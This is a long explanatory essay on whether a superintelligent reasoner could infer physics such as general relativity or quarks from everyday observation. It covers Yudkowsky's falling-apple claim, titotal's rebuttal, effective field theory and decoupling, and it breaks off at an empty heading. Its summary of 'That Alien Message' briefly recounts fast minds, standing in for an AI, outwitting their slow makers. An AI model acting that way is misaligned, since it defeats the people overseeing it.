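# Can Fundamental Physics Be Inferred from Everyday Observation? Decoupling of Scales and the Falling-Apple Argument

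## The falling-apple claim and the argument against it

Fundamental physics is the search for the basic constituents of the world and the laws they obey. Most of what physicists know about it comes from purpose-built experiments, such as measuring the pull between two lead balls, photographing an eclipse through a telescope, or smashing protons together. Everyday observation, meaning whatever unaided senses or an ordinary camera record of ordinary objects, has contributed much less. Some people attribute this to the limits of human reasoning, and think a far better reasoner could work out the fundamental laws from a few moments of video. Others think the video doesn't contain the necessary information. They appeal to effective field theory and the renormalization group, which explain why large-scale events hardly depend on what happens at much smaller distances.

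In discussions of AI risk, the dispute goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (22 May 2008). It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, always up or down by a factor of exactly 256. People read the changes as bits. After a month and a half the changes stop, and the 4,194,304 bits form a picture, a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits per cell. After years of work, two explanations remain. The grid is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a simple rule that updates a grid step by step. Ten years later a second grid arrives and rules out the automaton theories. A third gives the first information about accelerations, which leads physicists to make major revisions to their equations.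 The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Much later, people conclude that they live in a simulation whose makers are slow and not very intelligent, and they outwit the makers. The humans in the story represent a fast artificial mind, and the makers represent ordinary people.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently, and then makes the claim that drew the criticism. He says that a "Bayesian superintelligence" (a vastly capable reasoner that updates its probabilities correctly on every observation) with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", compared with Newtonian mechanics, "but still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that the reasoner might guess it from the first frame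 if it saw how a bent blade of grass holds its shape. The third frame matters because one picture gives a position, two give a speed and three give an acceleration, and gravity makes the apple accelerate. A blade of grass that sags under its own weight shows the effect of gravity even in a still picture.

### The theories in question

In Newtonian gravity, every mass attracts every other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant that has to be measured. The force on an apple and its resistance to acceleration are both proportional to its mass, so the mass cancels and all apples fall alike. Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, starts from the principle that all observers in uniform motion find the same laws and the same speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. This implies that moving clocks run slow and that mass is a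 form of energy. General relativity (1915) includes gravity by describing it as a curvature of space and time that matter and energy produce. A falling apple follows the straightest possible path through this curved spacetime. Where gravity is weak and things move slowly, general relativity's predictions are almost exactly Newton's.

Quantum mechanics, developed in the 1920s, describes matter and light on the scale of atoms. It gives the probabilities of measurement results, and it implies that an electron bound to an atom can have only certain energies. The Standard Model is the tested theory of the known particles, including quarks, electrons and the Higgs boson, and of every known force except gravity. The philosopher of physics Laura Ruetsche describes it as a set of interacting quantum field theories, which treat particles as excitations of fields that fill space, and calls its predictions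 "stupendously successful". Some physicists call the Standard Model combined with general relativity for weak gravity the Core Theory.

### Four things "infer" can mean

Someone who says that a reasoner could infer one of these theories from a video may mean any of four things:

- The reasoner thinks of the theory, so that its equations appear among the candidates.
- The reasoner keeps the theory under consideration, with enough probability to make a difference to what it predicts or does.
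- The reasoner favours the theory over its rivals because of the data.
- The reasoner establishes the theory: the data rule out serious rivals and pin down its constants, such as G and the speed of light for general relativity.

The history of quarks shows the difference between proposing a theory and establishing it. Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently proposed quarks in 1964. According to Scientific American's *Theorists, experimentalists and the bias in popular physics*, quarks would have remained a confident postulate without the experiments that Henry Kendall, Jerome Friedman and Richard Taylor ran at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in 1968.

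In his original sentence, Yudkowsky claims only that the reasoner would think of general relativity and keep it under consideration. He ranks Newton's theory higher and makes no claim about constants. His supporting reasons fit this claim. Bernhard Riemann worked out curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them. Mathematicians would have invented calculus without ever seeing a billiard ball accelerate. The physics of the universe is "not that complicated in an absolute sense". These are decent reasons to expect a strong reasoner to consider the theory, but none of them depends on the apple, so a mind with no webcam could arrive at it in the same way.

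It is harder to say what counts as considering a theory. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. This method already includes a computable version of general relativity before the camera is on. The claim therefore has content only if the theory's weight is large enough to matter, which depends heavily on how the reasoner rated simple theories before it saw any data.

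Even the geniuses in the story never establish the other universe's physics from pictures alone. Their early equations are "underspecified", and after millennia of frames the physics is still "not fully known". Their big advance comes after they get onto the aliens' network and read the aliens' physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had".

### titotal's reading

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a doctorate who works in computational physics, replied on 23 April 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The reply takes the passage as two claims. Given three frames of a falling apple and nothing else, a superintelligence would rank Newton's law of attraction near the top of its list of possible laws. Given one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass, it would assign a "decently high likelihood" to general relativity.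 Both claims are about favouring a theory, or something close to it.

titotal sees the milder reading, on which an AI invents the equations "just by idly playing around", and sets it aside. A monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equations without having deduced them, and what counts is whether the knowledge gained from the frames could achieve anything. As textual support the post cites the phrases "dominant hypothesis" and "under active consideration" (the story has "direct"). This is fair as a reading of what many people took from the passage, which is how titotal justifies it. It is still stronger than the text, because Yudkowsky wrote only that the reasoner "might guess" general relativity from the grass.

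The case against the strong reading is good. By titotal's calculations, the pull between two apples is far too weak for a webcam to register, and other causes, such as a camera aboard an accelerating spaceship, would produce the same frames. In the post, titotal also shows readers pictures of an apple and some grass, asks how a superintelligence might infer general relativity from them, and later reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs with neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's in the relevant code. This proves a little less than it seems to, because an artist who models an apple has seen real ones, and by Yudkowsky's standard even that weak correlation counts as information about the real world. But it does show that the same pixels can come from worlds with quite different laws, which makes it hard to favour one law on the basis of the pixels.

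In the post, titotal offers no argument against an AI merely thinking of general relativity, and concedes that the laws of physics are "not that complicated to write down" and that an AI could see mutual attraction between masses as a possibility. But titotal objects more strongly to the AI considering the theory, arguing that with only these frames to explain there is "absolutely no reason to consider general relativity at all", because simpler physics explains them. This objection does address what Yudkowsky wrote. It rests on Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler theories, so he and titotal disagree about how much probability a reasoner should give to a theory that is more complicated than its data require. More frames of the same apple would do little to settle that disagreement.

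### Energy per particle

titotal's objections turn on weak forces and coarse cameras. A separate objection turns on energy. The electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains in crossing a voltage of one volt, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Physicists classify processes by their energy scale, which is the typical energy per particle, and the total can mislead badly. An apple of 0.1 kg that falls one metre gains nearly a joule, or 6 × 10¹⁸ eV. That is some 450,000 times the energy of a proton collision in the Large Hadron Collider, the biggest particle accelerator in the world. But the apple spreads it over about 6 × 10²⁵ protons and neutrons, which leaves each of them with a ten-millionth of an electronvolt.

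| Process or object | Approximate energy per particle |
|---|---|
| Apple after a fall of one metre | 0.0000001 eV per proton or neutron |
| Air molecule at room temperature | 0.04 eV |
| Visible light | 1.7 to 3.2 eV per photon |
| Chemical bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 eV |
| Removal of the electron from a hydrogen atom | 13.6 eV |
| Alpha particle from the americium in a smoke detector | 5.5 million eV |
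| Energy equivalent of the top quark's mass | 173 billion eV |
| Proton collision in the Large Hadron Collider | 13.6 trillion eV |

Higher-energy probes can resolve shorter distances. A photon's wavelength in nanometres is 1,240 divided by its energy in electronvolts, so 2 eV light has a wavelength of about 620 nanometres and blurs anything much smaller. Resolving detail the size of a proton takes a probe with an energy of roughly a billion electronvolts.

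### The argument from insensitivity

A commenter called EHeller gave a short version of the energy objection on the forum LessWrong, writing that "you could never figure out quarks by making careful measurements of tennis balls". EHeller mentions a doctorate in physics elsewhere on the site. The comment appears under Yudkowsky's post "Hand vs. Fingers" of 30 March 2008, whose point, according to MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Hand vs. Fingers* (2012), is that a thing does not stop existing because it reduces to smaller parts. The comment must date from 2012 or later, since the commenters refer to the Higgs boson as already detected.

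EHeller argues that infinitely many low-level theories could lead to a plane that flies, so we cannot identify the correct one by observing that planes fly. Similarly, at the atomic scale, a physicist can calculate the energy levels of hydrogen without knowing the mass of the top quark, and so cannot find that mass by measuring those levels.

Spelled out and applied to everyday observation in general, the argument runs:

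1. Everyday observation involves low energies and modest precision.
2. Low-energy events depend on high-energy physics only through a few constants and tiny corrections.
3. No reasoner can learn from data what the data do not depend on.
4. So everyday observation cannot fix fundamental physics.

EHeller's version is stronger than this one because it rules out inferring fundamental physics even from careful measurements of tennis balls. But a reasoner with precise enough data could in principle detect even a tiny correction. The argument therefore works only if the corrections in premise 2 are too small for everyday observation to detect, which is a quantitative question.

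Premise 2 rests on the renormalization group, which the physicist Kenneth Wilson developed. Quanta Magazine (2020) describes it as a mathematical crank that turns a theory of the atoms in a billiard ball into a theory of molecules, then of clusters of molecules, and so on. EHeller points out that symmetries are an exception. They survive the move to larger scales, so theorists could predict at least one Higgs-type particle long before any machine could make one, though they could not predict its mass. The next two sections test the premise, first for heavy particles and then for the broader fact that different small-scale theories can look the same at large scales.

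The premise is also limited in scope. It applies to high-energy physics, such as quarks and the Higgs boson, but not to general relativity as it describes apples and planets, because gravity acts over the longest distances known. If webcam video is not enough to distinguish general relativity from Newtonian gravity, that is because their predictions differ only minutely where gravity is weak. So the tennis-ball argument, even if it is sound, does not refute Yudkowsky's example. For gravity, the argument depends entirely on the words "modest precision" in premise 1, which the section on how much video would separate rival theories of gravity quantifies.

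The other half of premise 1, that everyday observation involves only low energies, is open to challenge. The nuclear reactions that power the Sun each release millions of electronvolts, and many homes have a smoke detector that contains a source of alpha particles. The sections on what everyday things reveal about relativity, quantum mechanics and particles discuss other ways fundamental physics may show up in daily life.

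Both sides accept premise 3. Yudkowsky agrees that each new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has exactly zero correlation "across the probable worlds you imagine". The last phrase leaves a way round the argument, because which worlds are probable depends on the reasoner's prior, the probabilities it gives to theories before it sees any data. If a reasoner's prior favours simple theories, and most of the simple theories with apples in them also have quarks in them, then an apple is evidence of quarks for that reasoner, even if no detail of the quarks affects the fall. The section on simplicity and consistency covers how much evidence a prior of this kind could supply.

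In the argument's conclusion, "fixing" a theory means establishing it. A reasoner that accepted all three premises could still think of general relativity or quarks and consider them possible. The section before the report's conclusion discusses how useful that would be to a superintelligent AI.

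## How heavy particles drop out of low-energy physics

The tennis-ball argument depends on its second premise, that low-energy events depend on high-energy physics only through a few constants and tiny corrections. Engineers rely on something like it. Manohar (2018) points out in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* that they can design a bridge without knowing anything about the strong nuclear force or quantum gravity, because they can find the stiffness of steel by testing it. Brauner (2024) gives historical examples in *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry*. Newton could treat each planet as a point because its mass was all he needed to know about its interior. Quantum mechanics explains chemistry using little more than the masses and charges of atomic nuclei, and radioactivity is one of the rare exceptions.

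An effective field theory turns this habit into a method with a known margin of error. It is accurate below a stated energy, the cutoff, and accounts for the effects of everything above it with a few measured numbers plus small corrections. Whether premise 2 is strong enough to support the argument depends on how small those corrections are.

### A cluster of charges seen from afar

Ordinary electrostatics already shows the pattern. Manohar takes a cluster of electric charges spread over a region of size a, and an observer who measures the electric potential V at a much larger distance r. The potential is a series:

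V = (1/r) × [c₀ + c₁(a/r) + c₂(a/r)² + …]

Here c₀ is the total charge, c₁ describes how lopsided the cluster is, and the later coefficients describe finer features. All are usually of order one. For a cluster one millimetre across and an observer one metre away, a/r is a thousandth. Lopsidedness changes the potential by about one part in a thousand, and the next feature by about one part in a million.

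An observer whose instruments are accurate to one per cent therefore learns only the total charge, and countless arrangements of charge would give the same readings. To learn more, the observer can either measure more precisely or move closer. Particle physicists can likewise do precise experiments at low energy or collide particles at high energy. Even precise readings give only products such as c₁a and c₂a², so the observer can only estimate the size a by assuming that the coefficients are near one.

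Suppose the cluster consists of smaller clumps, each of size d. Manohar notes that a distant observer can find d only from patterns among the later coefficients, and that this is much easier for someone who already knows there is a second size. This matters for claims about ideal reasoners, because a reasoner with good prior ideas could learn more from the same readings. But if the instruments register only c₀, there is no pattern to find, and even a good idea about d remains a guess.

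### Building an effective theory

Quantum field theorists work with energies rather than distances, so the ratio a/r becomes E/Λ, where E is the energy of the process and Λ is the cutoff.

To build an effective theory, a physicist chooses Λ and lists the particles light enough to appear below it. For light with much less energy than the electron's mass (511,000 eV), the list can contain only the photon. The physicist then writes down a Lagrangian, the formula that generates a field theory's equations. It is a sum of terms, each a product of fields multiplied by a coefficient. Each term describes one way for particles to move or interact, and its coefficient sets the term's strength.

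The Lagrangian has to contain every term that the symmetries of the problem allow. The symmetries include that of special relativity and gauge invariance, which for light means that measurable results depend on the electric and magnetic fields and not on the potentials behind them. Sean Carroll's 2013 blog post *How Quantum Field Theory Becomes “Effective”* explains that the high-energy processes left out of the theory will in general generate all the allowed terms, so none can be dropped arbitrarily. Weinberg (2021), in *On the Development of Effective Field Theory*, makes the stronger claim that if the theory contains every allowed term, "the result can't be wrong", because it only expresses the principles that went into it.

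The list of allowed terms is infinite, but dimensional analysis makes it manageable. In units where the speed of light and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) both equal one, every quantity has units of energy raised to some power, called its dimension. Mass has dimension 1, while length and time have dimension −1. A Lagrangian is an energy per unit volume, so it has dimension 4. A scalar field φ, the simplest kind of field, has a single value at each point and contributes a kinetic term ½(dφ/dt)². The time derivative adds 1 to the dimension, so φ must have dimension 1 for the squared term to have dimension 4. By similar reasoning, the electron's field has dimension 3/2, and electric and magnetic fields have dimension 2.

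Now take a term whose fields multiply to dimension d. Its coefficient must have dimension 4 − d, so that the whole comes to 4. The natural energy for setting the coefficient's size is Λ, which makes it c/Λ^(d−4), where c is a pure number. The term's contribution to an amplitude (the quantity whose square gives a probability) must also be a pure number, and the only other energy around is E. The contribution is therefore roughly

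c × (E/Λ)^(d−4)

The subject relies mainly on this power-counting rule. If E/Λ is a thousandth, terms of dimension 5 contribute at the level of one part in a thousand and terms of dimension 6 at one part in a million. A physicist who needs an accuracy of one part in a million can therefore ignore nearly all of the infinitely many terms. Manohar notes that the rule is easy to prove for simple processes but harder for those with loops, in which particles appear and vanish within the process and can carry any energy. The rule still holds for loops if the physicist handles them properly.

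### Relevant, marginal and irrelevant terms

The exponent d − 4 sorts the terms into three kinds. Terms with d below 4 are relevant, which means that their effects grow as the energy falls. Terms with d equal to 4 are marginal and stay about level. Terms with d above 4 are irrelevant and fade. Manohar's *Effective Field Theories*, lectures from 1996, derives this by stretching all distances by a factor s and asking what happens to each coefficient. For a scalar field, with a stretch of ten (which means a tenth of the energy), the results are:

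| Term | Dimension d | Kind | Effect at a tenth of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ² (the particle's mass) | 2 | Relevant | 100 times larger |
| φ³ | 3 | Relevant | 10 times larger |
| φ⁴ | 4 | Marginal | About the same |
| φ⁶ | 6 | Irrelevant | 100 times smaller |
| φ⁸ | 8 | Irrelevant | 10,000 times smaller |

Carroll points out that there are few positive integers up to four, so only a handful of terms survive at low energies, whatever happens at high energies. Many different high-energy completions (deeper theories that reduce to the same effective theory) leave the same terms. The next section explains this convergence, which physicists call universality.

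"Irrelevant" is a misleading word, because an irrelevant term may be the only one that produces a given effect, such as proton decay. The symmetries of the Standard Model forbid every term up to dimension 5 that would let a proton decay. Terms of dimension 6 could cause the decay, and Manohar estimates that protons would last about 10³⁰ years if the scale of these terms is 10¹⁵ GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts). With a dimension-5 term at the same scale, protons would last about a year.

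Marginal couplings drift slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the energy. The strong coupling, which measures the strength of the force between quarks, is about 0.118 at 91 GeV and about 0.22 at 4 GeV. The top quark affects the proton's mass through this drift.

### The blue sky

The colour of the sky follows from symmetry and dimensional analysis, with almost no information about atoms. In *Introduction to Effective Field Theory*, Holstein first does the standard quantum-mechanical calculation for a hydrogen atom, which sums over all the atom's excited states. He then derives the same dependence on colour without considering the atom's internal structure.

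Sunlight has a wavelength of about 500 nanometres, and an atom is roughly 0.1 nanometres across, so the effective theory can treat the atom as a neutral point. Light can still scatter from it, and the task is to find the lowest-dimension term that allows this.

1. Gauge invariance means that the term can contain only the electric field **E** and the magnetic field **B**.
2. One photon arrives and one leaves, so the term must contain two powers of these fields. The atom looks the same from every direction, which leaves **E**², **B**² and **E**·**B**.
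3. A mirror reflection reverses **E** but not **B**, so it would change the sign of **E**·**B**. Electromagnetism is the same in a mirror, which rules that term out.
4. The atom's own field has dimension 3/2 and appears twice, for a total of 3. **E**² or **B**² adds 4, so d = 7.
5. The coefficient has dimension −3, which makes it a volume. The only length available is the atom's size a₀, so the coefficient is a₀³ times a number of order one.
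6. Each factor of **E** or **B** brings in one power of the light's frequency ω. The amplitude is proportional to a₀³ω², and the probability of scattering is proportional to a₀⁶ω⁴.

Air therefore scatters high-frequency light much more strongly. Manohar assumes blue light has twice the frequency of red, which makes its scattering 16 times stronger. For blue at 450 nanometres and red at 700, the factor is about 6. The full calculation adds a correction of order (ω/ΔE)², where ΔE is the energy needed to excite the atom. For hydrogen, ΔE is about 10 eV, so the correction for visible light is several per cent.

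Any small neutral object with these symmetries scatters light in proportion to the fourth power of the light's frequency. Someone who found this pattern in the light of a blue sky could infer that the scatterers are much smaller than a wavelength of light, but could infer nothing from it about electrons or nuclei. The brightness of the sky depends on the number of molecules multiplied by a₀⁶, and the bending of light by air depends on the number multiplied by a₀³, so a careful observer who measured both could solve for the number and the size. Low-energy data can thus reveal a short distance when its effects are big enough to measure. They are big enough here because there are about 2 × 10²⁹ molecules above each square metre of ground.

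The same counting gives a stronger suppression for light scattering off light. Two photons can interact through a loop of electrons, but the lowest-dimension term that gauge invariance allows has four powers of the fields, so d = 8. The scale Λ is the electron's mass. For photons of 2 eV, (E/Λ)⁴ is about 2 × 10⁻²², which is why two torch beams pass straight through each other.

### The decoupling theorem

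Power counting assumes that heavy particles affect low-energy processes only through the coefficients. This isn't obvious, because heavy particles contribute to these processes even when there is far too little energy to produce them. According to *Quantum Chromodynamics and the Precision Phenomenology of Heavy Quarks* (2018), collisions at energies of around 1 GeV never produce top quarks, which appear only within loops. Those loops include contributions from arbitrarily high energies, and some of these contributions grow with the heavy particle's mass.

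Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone settled the matter for a large class of theories in 1975. Kazama and Yao (1981), in *Decoupling, Effective Lagrangian, and Gauge Hierarchy in Spontaneously Broken Non-Abelian Gauge Theories*, give a precise definition. Take a theory with light particles of mass m, heavy particles of mass M and a coupling g. The heavy particles decouple if, apart from a change in how one normalises the fields,

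low-energy results of the full theory (g, m, M) = results of a light-particle theory (g′, m′) + terms of order 1/M

The light-particle theory contains no heavy particles. Its constants g′ and m′ differ from g and m, sometimes greatly, but anyone who measures g′ and m′ directly does not need to know how M contributed to them.

The proof sorts the heavy particles' contributions by dimension. Those with negative dimension shrink as M grows. The others may be large, but they have the same form as terms already in the light-particle theory, so changing its constants absorbs them. For the theory of quarks, *Decoupling relations, effective Lagrangians and low-energy theorems* reports that a quark of mass m_h drops out of measurements at a much lower energy μ, up to terms of order μ/m_h.

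The theorem has conditions:

- The energies must be far below M.
- The light-particle theory must be renormalizable, which means that it can do without irrelevant terms and still give finite answers.
- The proof goes order by order in an expansion in powers of the couplings.
- The original theorem covers theories without spontaneous symmetry breaking.

Spontaneous symmetry breaking occurs when the laws have a symmetry that the lowest-energy state lacks. In the Standard Model, the Higgs field has a non-zero value V throughout empty space, which hides a symmetry of the weak force. A particle's mass is proportional to its coupling multiplied by V. Kazama and Yao point out two ways to make such a particle heavy. If V grows while the couplings stay fixed, decoupling should hold, and they prove that it does in a simplified model. If the coupling grows while V stays fixed, the light-particle theory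 stops being renormalizable and heavy particles leave effects that don't fade.

The top quark is heavy because its coupling to the Higgs field is large, about 1 compared with about 0.000003 for the electron, while V is the same for both. It therefore doesn't fully decouple from processes that involve the weak force or the Higgs boson. *Effect of heavy particles in low-energy light-particle processes*, from 1979, reports that if the Higgs boson is light, heavy quarks affect its interactions through a single loop. Kazama and Yao caution that effects like this are often hard to observe because they are suppressed by extra powers of small couplings. The section on what everyday things reveal about particles covers exceptions found by experimenters.

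These exceptions hardly weaken the case for everyday matter. Brauner observes that virtually everything we see at large scales results from gravity, or from electromagnetism combined with quantum mechanics. The symmetries of electromagnetism and the strong force are unbroken, and the theorem applies to both. A light particle can also go undetected because it interacts very weakly, but the theorem covers only heavy particles.

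Appelquist and Carazzone proved the theorem for the leading approximation. *The decoupling theorem in effective scalar field theory* later used Wilson's renormalization group to prove, for scalar fields, that an effective theory of the light particle alone can approximate the full theory as closely as one likes below the heavy mass. The effective theory's irrelevant terms make this possible, and they also retain information about the heavy particle.

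### Matching, and Fermi's constant

Matching is a way to calculate the constants of a low-energy effective theory from a high-energy theory. A physicist calculates the same low-energy process in both theories and sets the effective theory's constants so that the results agree. If nobody knows the high-energy theory, experimenters measure the constants instead.

Fermi's theory of the weak force has been through both stages. In the 1930s Fermi described the decay of a neutron into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino as an event at a single point. Four fields of dimension 3/2 make a term of dimension 6, so the coefficient, Fermi's constant G_F, has dimension −2. Physicists get its value, 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻², from the lifetime of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Once G_F is known, the theory predicts the energies and polarization of the electrons from muon decay with no further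 adjustment. Physicists used the theory for decades before anyone detected a W boson.

In the Standard Model the decay doesn't happen at a point. The particles exchange a W boson, and Quevedo and Schachner (2024), in *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model*, explain that the large mass of the W and its partner, the Z boson, is the reason for the weak force's short range. Exchanging a W of mass M_W, with coupling g and energy-momentum p, contributes a factor that one can expand at low energy, as in *Effective field theories for quantum chromo- and electrodynamics* (2016):

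g²/(M_W² − p²) = (g²/M_W²) × (1 + p²/M_W² + …)

The leading part no longer depends on p, so it acts like an interaction at a point. Matching it to Fermi's term gives G_F/√2 = g²/(8M_W²).

This equation has one measured number on the left and two unknowns on the right, so even a perfect measurement of G_F would determine only their ratio, M_W/g ≈ 123 GeV. A W boson with a mass of 12 GeV and a coupling of 0.1 would fit, and so would one with a mass of 123 GeV and a coupling of 1. The real values are about 80 GeV and 0.65.

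The next term in the expansion depends on the W boson's mass separately from its coupling, but it is smaller than the first by a factor of about p²/M_W². In neutron decay, where the available energy is about 1.3 million eV, that factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In muon decay it is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so an extremely precise experiment could begin to separate the mass from the coupling. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produced W bosons directly in collisions in 1983.

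Fermi's constant still gave a hint about high energies. Because it has a dimension, we can convert it into an energy, 1/√G_F, which is about 290 GeV. Fermi's theory has to fail around or below that energy, and it did. Low-energy data can therefore indicate roughly where new physics begins, even when they leave open what it is. A falling apple doesn't provide this hint, because the hint requires a process that the weak force dominates, such as muon or neutron decay.

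### The top quark in the proton

A proton's mass comes mostly from the energy of the strong force that confines its quarks. The scale at which the strong coupling becomes large sets this energy. The top quark is about 185 times heavier than the proton, yet it affects this scale because it changes how the coupling varies with energy.

The derivation in *Beyond the Standard Model in Many Directions* goes as follows. The inverse of the strong coupling rises with the logarithm of the energy, and the slope is (33 − 2n)/6π, where n is the number of kinds of quark light enough to take part. With all six kinds, the slope is 21/6π. Below the top quark's mass it is 23/6π, then 25/6π below the bottom quark's mass, and 27/6π below the charm quark's. Suppose the coupling has a fixed value at some very high energy, and make the top quark heavier by a factor x. The slope now changes from 21/6π to 23/6π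 at a higher energy, so by the time one gets down to low energies the inverse coupling is smaller by (2/6π) ln x. In the last stretch, where the slope is 27/6π, this is equivalent to raising the energy at which the coupling becomes large by a factor of x^(2/27). Hence

proton mass ∝ (top quark mass)^(2/27)

If the top quark were twice as heavy, the proton would be about 5 per cent heavier. If it were ten times lighter, the formula makes the proton about 16 per cent lighter, which Chris Quigg rounds to 20 per cent in *Top-ology*. He concludes that we must know the top quark's properties to understand the origin of the proton's mass.

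So the top quark does affect the weight of an apple, but a reasoner can't infer the top quark from that weight. Manohar's example of a bridge-builder shows why. By the formula above, the density of steel depends on the top quark's mass, and designing a bridge would be very hard if the builder had to calculate that density from high-energy physics. But the builder measures the density, and the measured value already includes whatever the top quark contributes. Physicists who study hydrogen likewise use the measured mass of the proton, 938 million eV, so they don't need the top quark's mass, as EHeller pointed out.

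The formula also holds only if the strong coupling is fixed at high energy. *DIS and Beyond* (2013) justifies fixing it there on the grounds that a unified theory of the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces would do so. Without such a theory, one can choose any mass for the top quark and then adjust the high-energy coupling until the predicted proton mass is 938 million eV. As with Fermi's constant, one measurement cannot determine two unknowns. Someone with independent grounds for a particular high-energy coupling could work out the top quark's mass from the proton's, assuming the rest of the theory. The section on simplicity and consistency discusses whether a preference for simple theories could supply those grounds.

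### How small the corrections are

The W boson and the top quark have masses of about 10¹¹ eV. After their effects on the measured constants, the first corrections they leave in ordinary matter generally come from terms of dimension 6, so the rule gives (E/Λ)². For a carbon bond of 3.6 eV:

(3.6 / 10¹¹)² ≈ 10⁻²¹

This estimate may be too small, because an electron's momentum in an atom is large compared with its binding energy. In energy units the momentum is about 3,700 eV for hydrogen. Manohar uses it in his 1996 lectures to estimate the weak force's effect on hydrogen's energy levels, and gets about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Even this larger effect is more than ten orders of magnitude too small to detect in a bond energy measured to one part in ten thousand. After its one-metre fall, the apple has a ten-millionth of an electronvolt of kinetic energy per proton or neutron, for which the rule gives about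 10⁻³⁶.

Weinberg suggests that the scale of physics beyond the Standard Model may be higher still, at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ GeV. Even at the lower end, the same calculation for a carbon bond gives about 10⁻⁴⁷.

A large number of atoms can make up for this suppression, as it does in the sky, when the suppressed process produces separate events that someone can count, such as scattered photons or radioactive decays. It doesn't help much when the process shifts a value that all the atoms share, such as the energy of a bond. Averaging over many atoms can make the measurement more precise, but to recognise the shift, the reasoner also has to calculate the value without it to 15 or 20 digits.

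The effects of heavy particles are easier to detect when they break a symmetry that larger effects respect. Electromagnetism and the strong force are the same in a mirror, but the weak force isn't. If an atom treats left and right differently, the weak force is the leading cause, so there is no larger effect to subtract. Manohar uses this case to warn that the size of a correction depends on what is being measured. Weinberg hopes to detect physics beyond the Standard Model in a similar way, through tiny corrections that may break symmetries that otherwise look exact. Measuring such effects still requires delicate instruments.

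### Two other small ratios

Decoupling is only one reason an apple appears to obey Newton's laws. Two others also involve small ratios, and people easily confuse them with decoupling.

The predictions of special relativity are close to Newton's when v²/c² is small, where v is an object's speed and c is the speed of light. An apple that has fallen one metre moves at 4.4 metres per second, so its v²/c² is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

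The other ratio is Planck's constant h (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) divided by the action of the motion, which is roughly energy multiplied by time. In quantum mechanics every possible path contributes to the outcome, and when the action is far larger than h, all paths except those very near the Newtonian path cancel out. The apple has about one joule of energy and falls for 0.45 seconds, so its action is about 0.44 joule-seconds and the ratio is about 10⁻³³.

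| Ratio | Falling apple | Electron in hydrogen | Hidden when the ratio is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| v²/c² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Special relativity |
| Planck's constant / action | 10⁻³³ | About 1 | Quantum mechanics |
| (Energy per particle / 10¹¹ eV)² | 10⁻³⁶ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ (10⁻¹⁵ using momentum) | The W boson, the top quark and other heavy particles |

The effects of quantum mechanics, relativity and heavy particles are all far too small to notice in a falling apple, but in hydrogen their sizes differ widely. An electron in an atom has an action of about h, so quantum effects are large, and atoms could not exist as they do without them. Relativity shifts hydrogen's energy levels by a few parts in 100,000, which is close to what an ordinary spectroscope can resolve. Light, which anyone can see, moves at c. The effects of heavy particles remain too small to notice in all these cases, and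 detecting them more easily requires a process that has much more energy per particle or breaks a symmetry.

Effective field theory therefore isn't a general argument against inferring fundamental physics from everyday observation. An observer who wants evidence of relativity or quantum mechanics can stay at low energies and look at something other than a falling apple. Gravity has its own small ratio, discussed in the section on relativity.

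Even large quantum effects can be absorbed into measured constants. Brauner notes that the quantum behaviour of molecules affects bulk matter only through quantities such as specific heats and elastic moduli. An apple's firmness depends on Planck's constant, but squeezing the apple gives only a single number for its stiffness, and different small-scale laws could produce the same number. The detail is lost here because the measurement averages over an enormous number of molecules, not because a heavy particle has dropped out.

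## Why different small-scale theories look the same from afar

Averages such as an apple's stiffness leave out small-scale detail. Materials with quite different constituents can behave identically at large scales, sometimes with the same measured values, which physicists call universality. Universality is a harder problem than decoupling for inferring fundamental physics from everyday observation, because it can hide what sort of thing the world consists of, while decoupling hides only the properties of particles too heavy to produce.

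### Averaging, rescaling and repeating

Physicists once treated the cutoff, an energy above which they ignored everything, as a mathematical trick for avoiding infinite answers. They then tried to show that the choice of cutoff made no difference. In *We are all Wilsonians now* (Quantum Frontiers, 2013), the physicist John Preskill recounts how Kenneth Wilson treated the cutoff as part of the theory. Wilson imagined increasing the shortest distance in the theory while adjusting the theory to keep its low-energy predictions the same. He found that a few constants were enough to describe everything at low energies.

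The procedure is easiest to picture for a magnet. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins, each of which points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. One round of the procedure goes as follows:

1. Divide the grid into small blocks, say three spins by three.
2. Replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the block's spins point.
3. Shrink the picture until the new spins are as close together as the old ones were.
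4. Find the constants, such as the strength of the coupling between neighbours, that would make a grid of ordinary spins behave like the new grid.

Physicists then repeat the procedure on the new grid. The constants change with each round, and their path is called a flow. A fixed point is a set of constants that a round leaves unchanged.

The procedure works best for uniform materials. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience*, a 2025 paper on brain networks, notes that the standard form assumes homogeneity, symmetry and locality (each part interacts only with nearby parts). A glass of water meets these conditions much better than a brain does.

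### The central limit theorem

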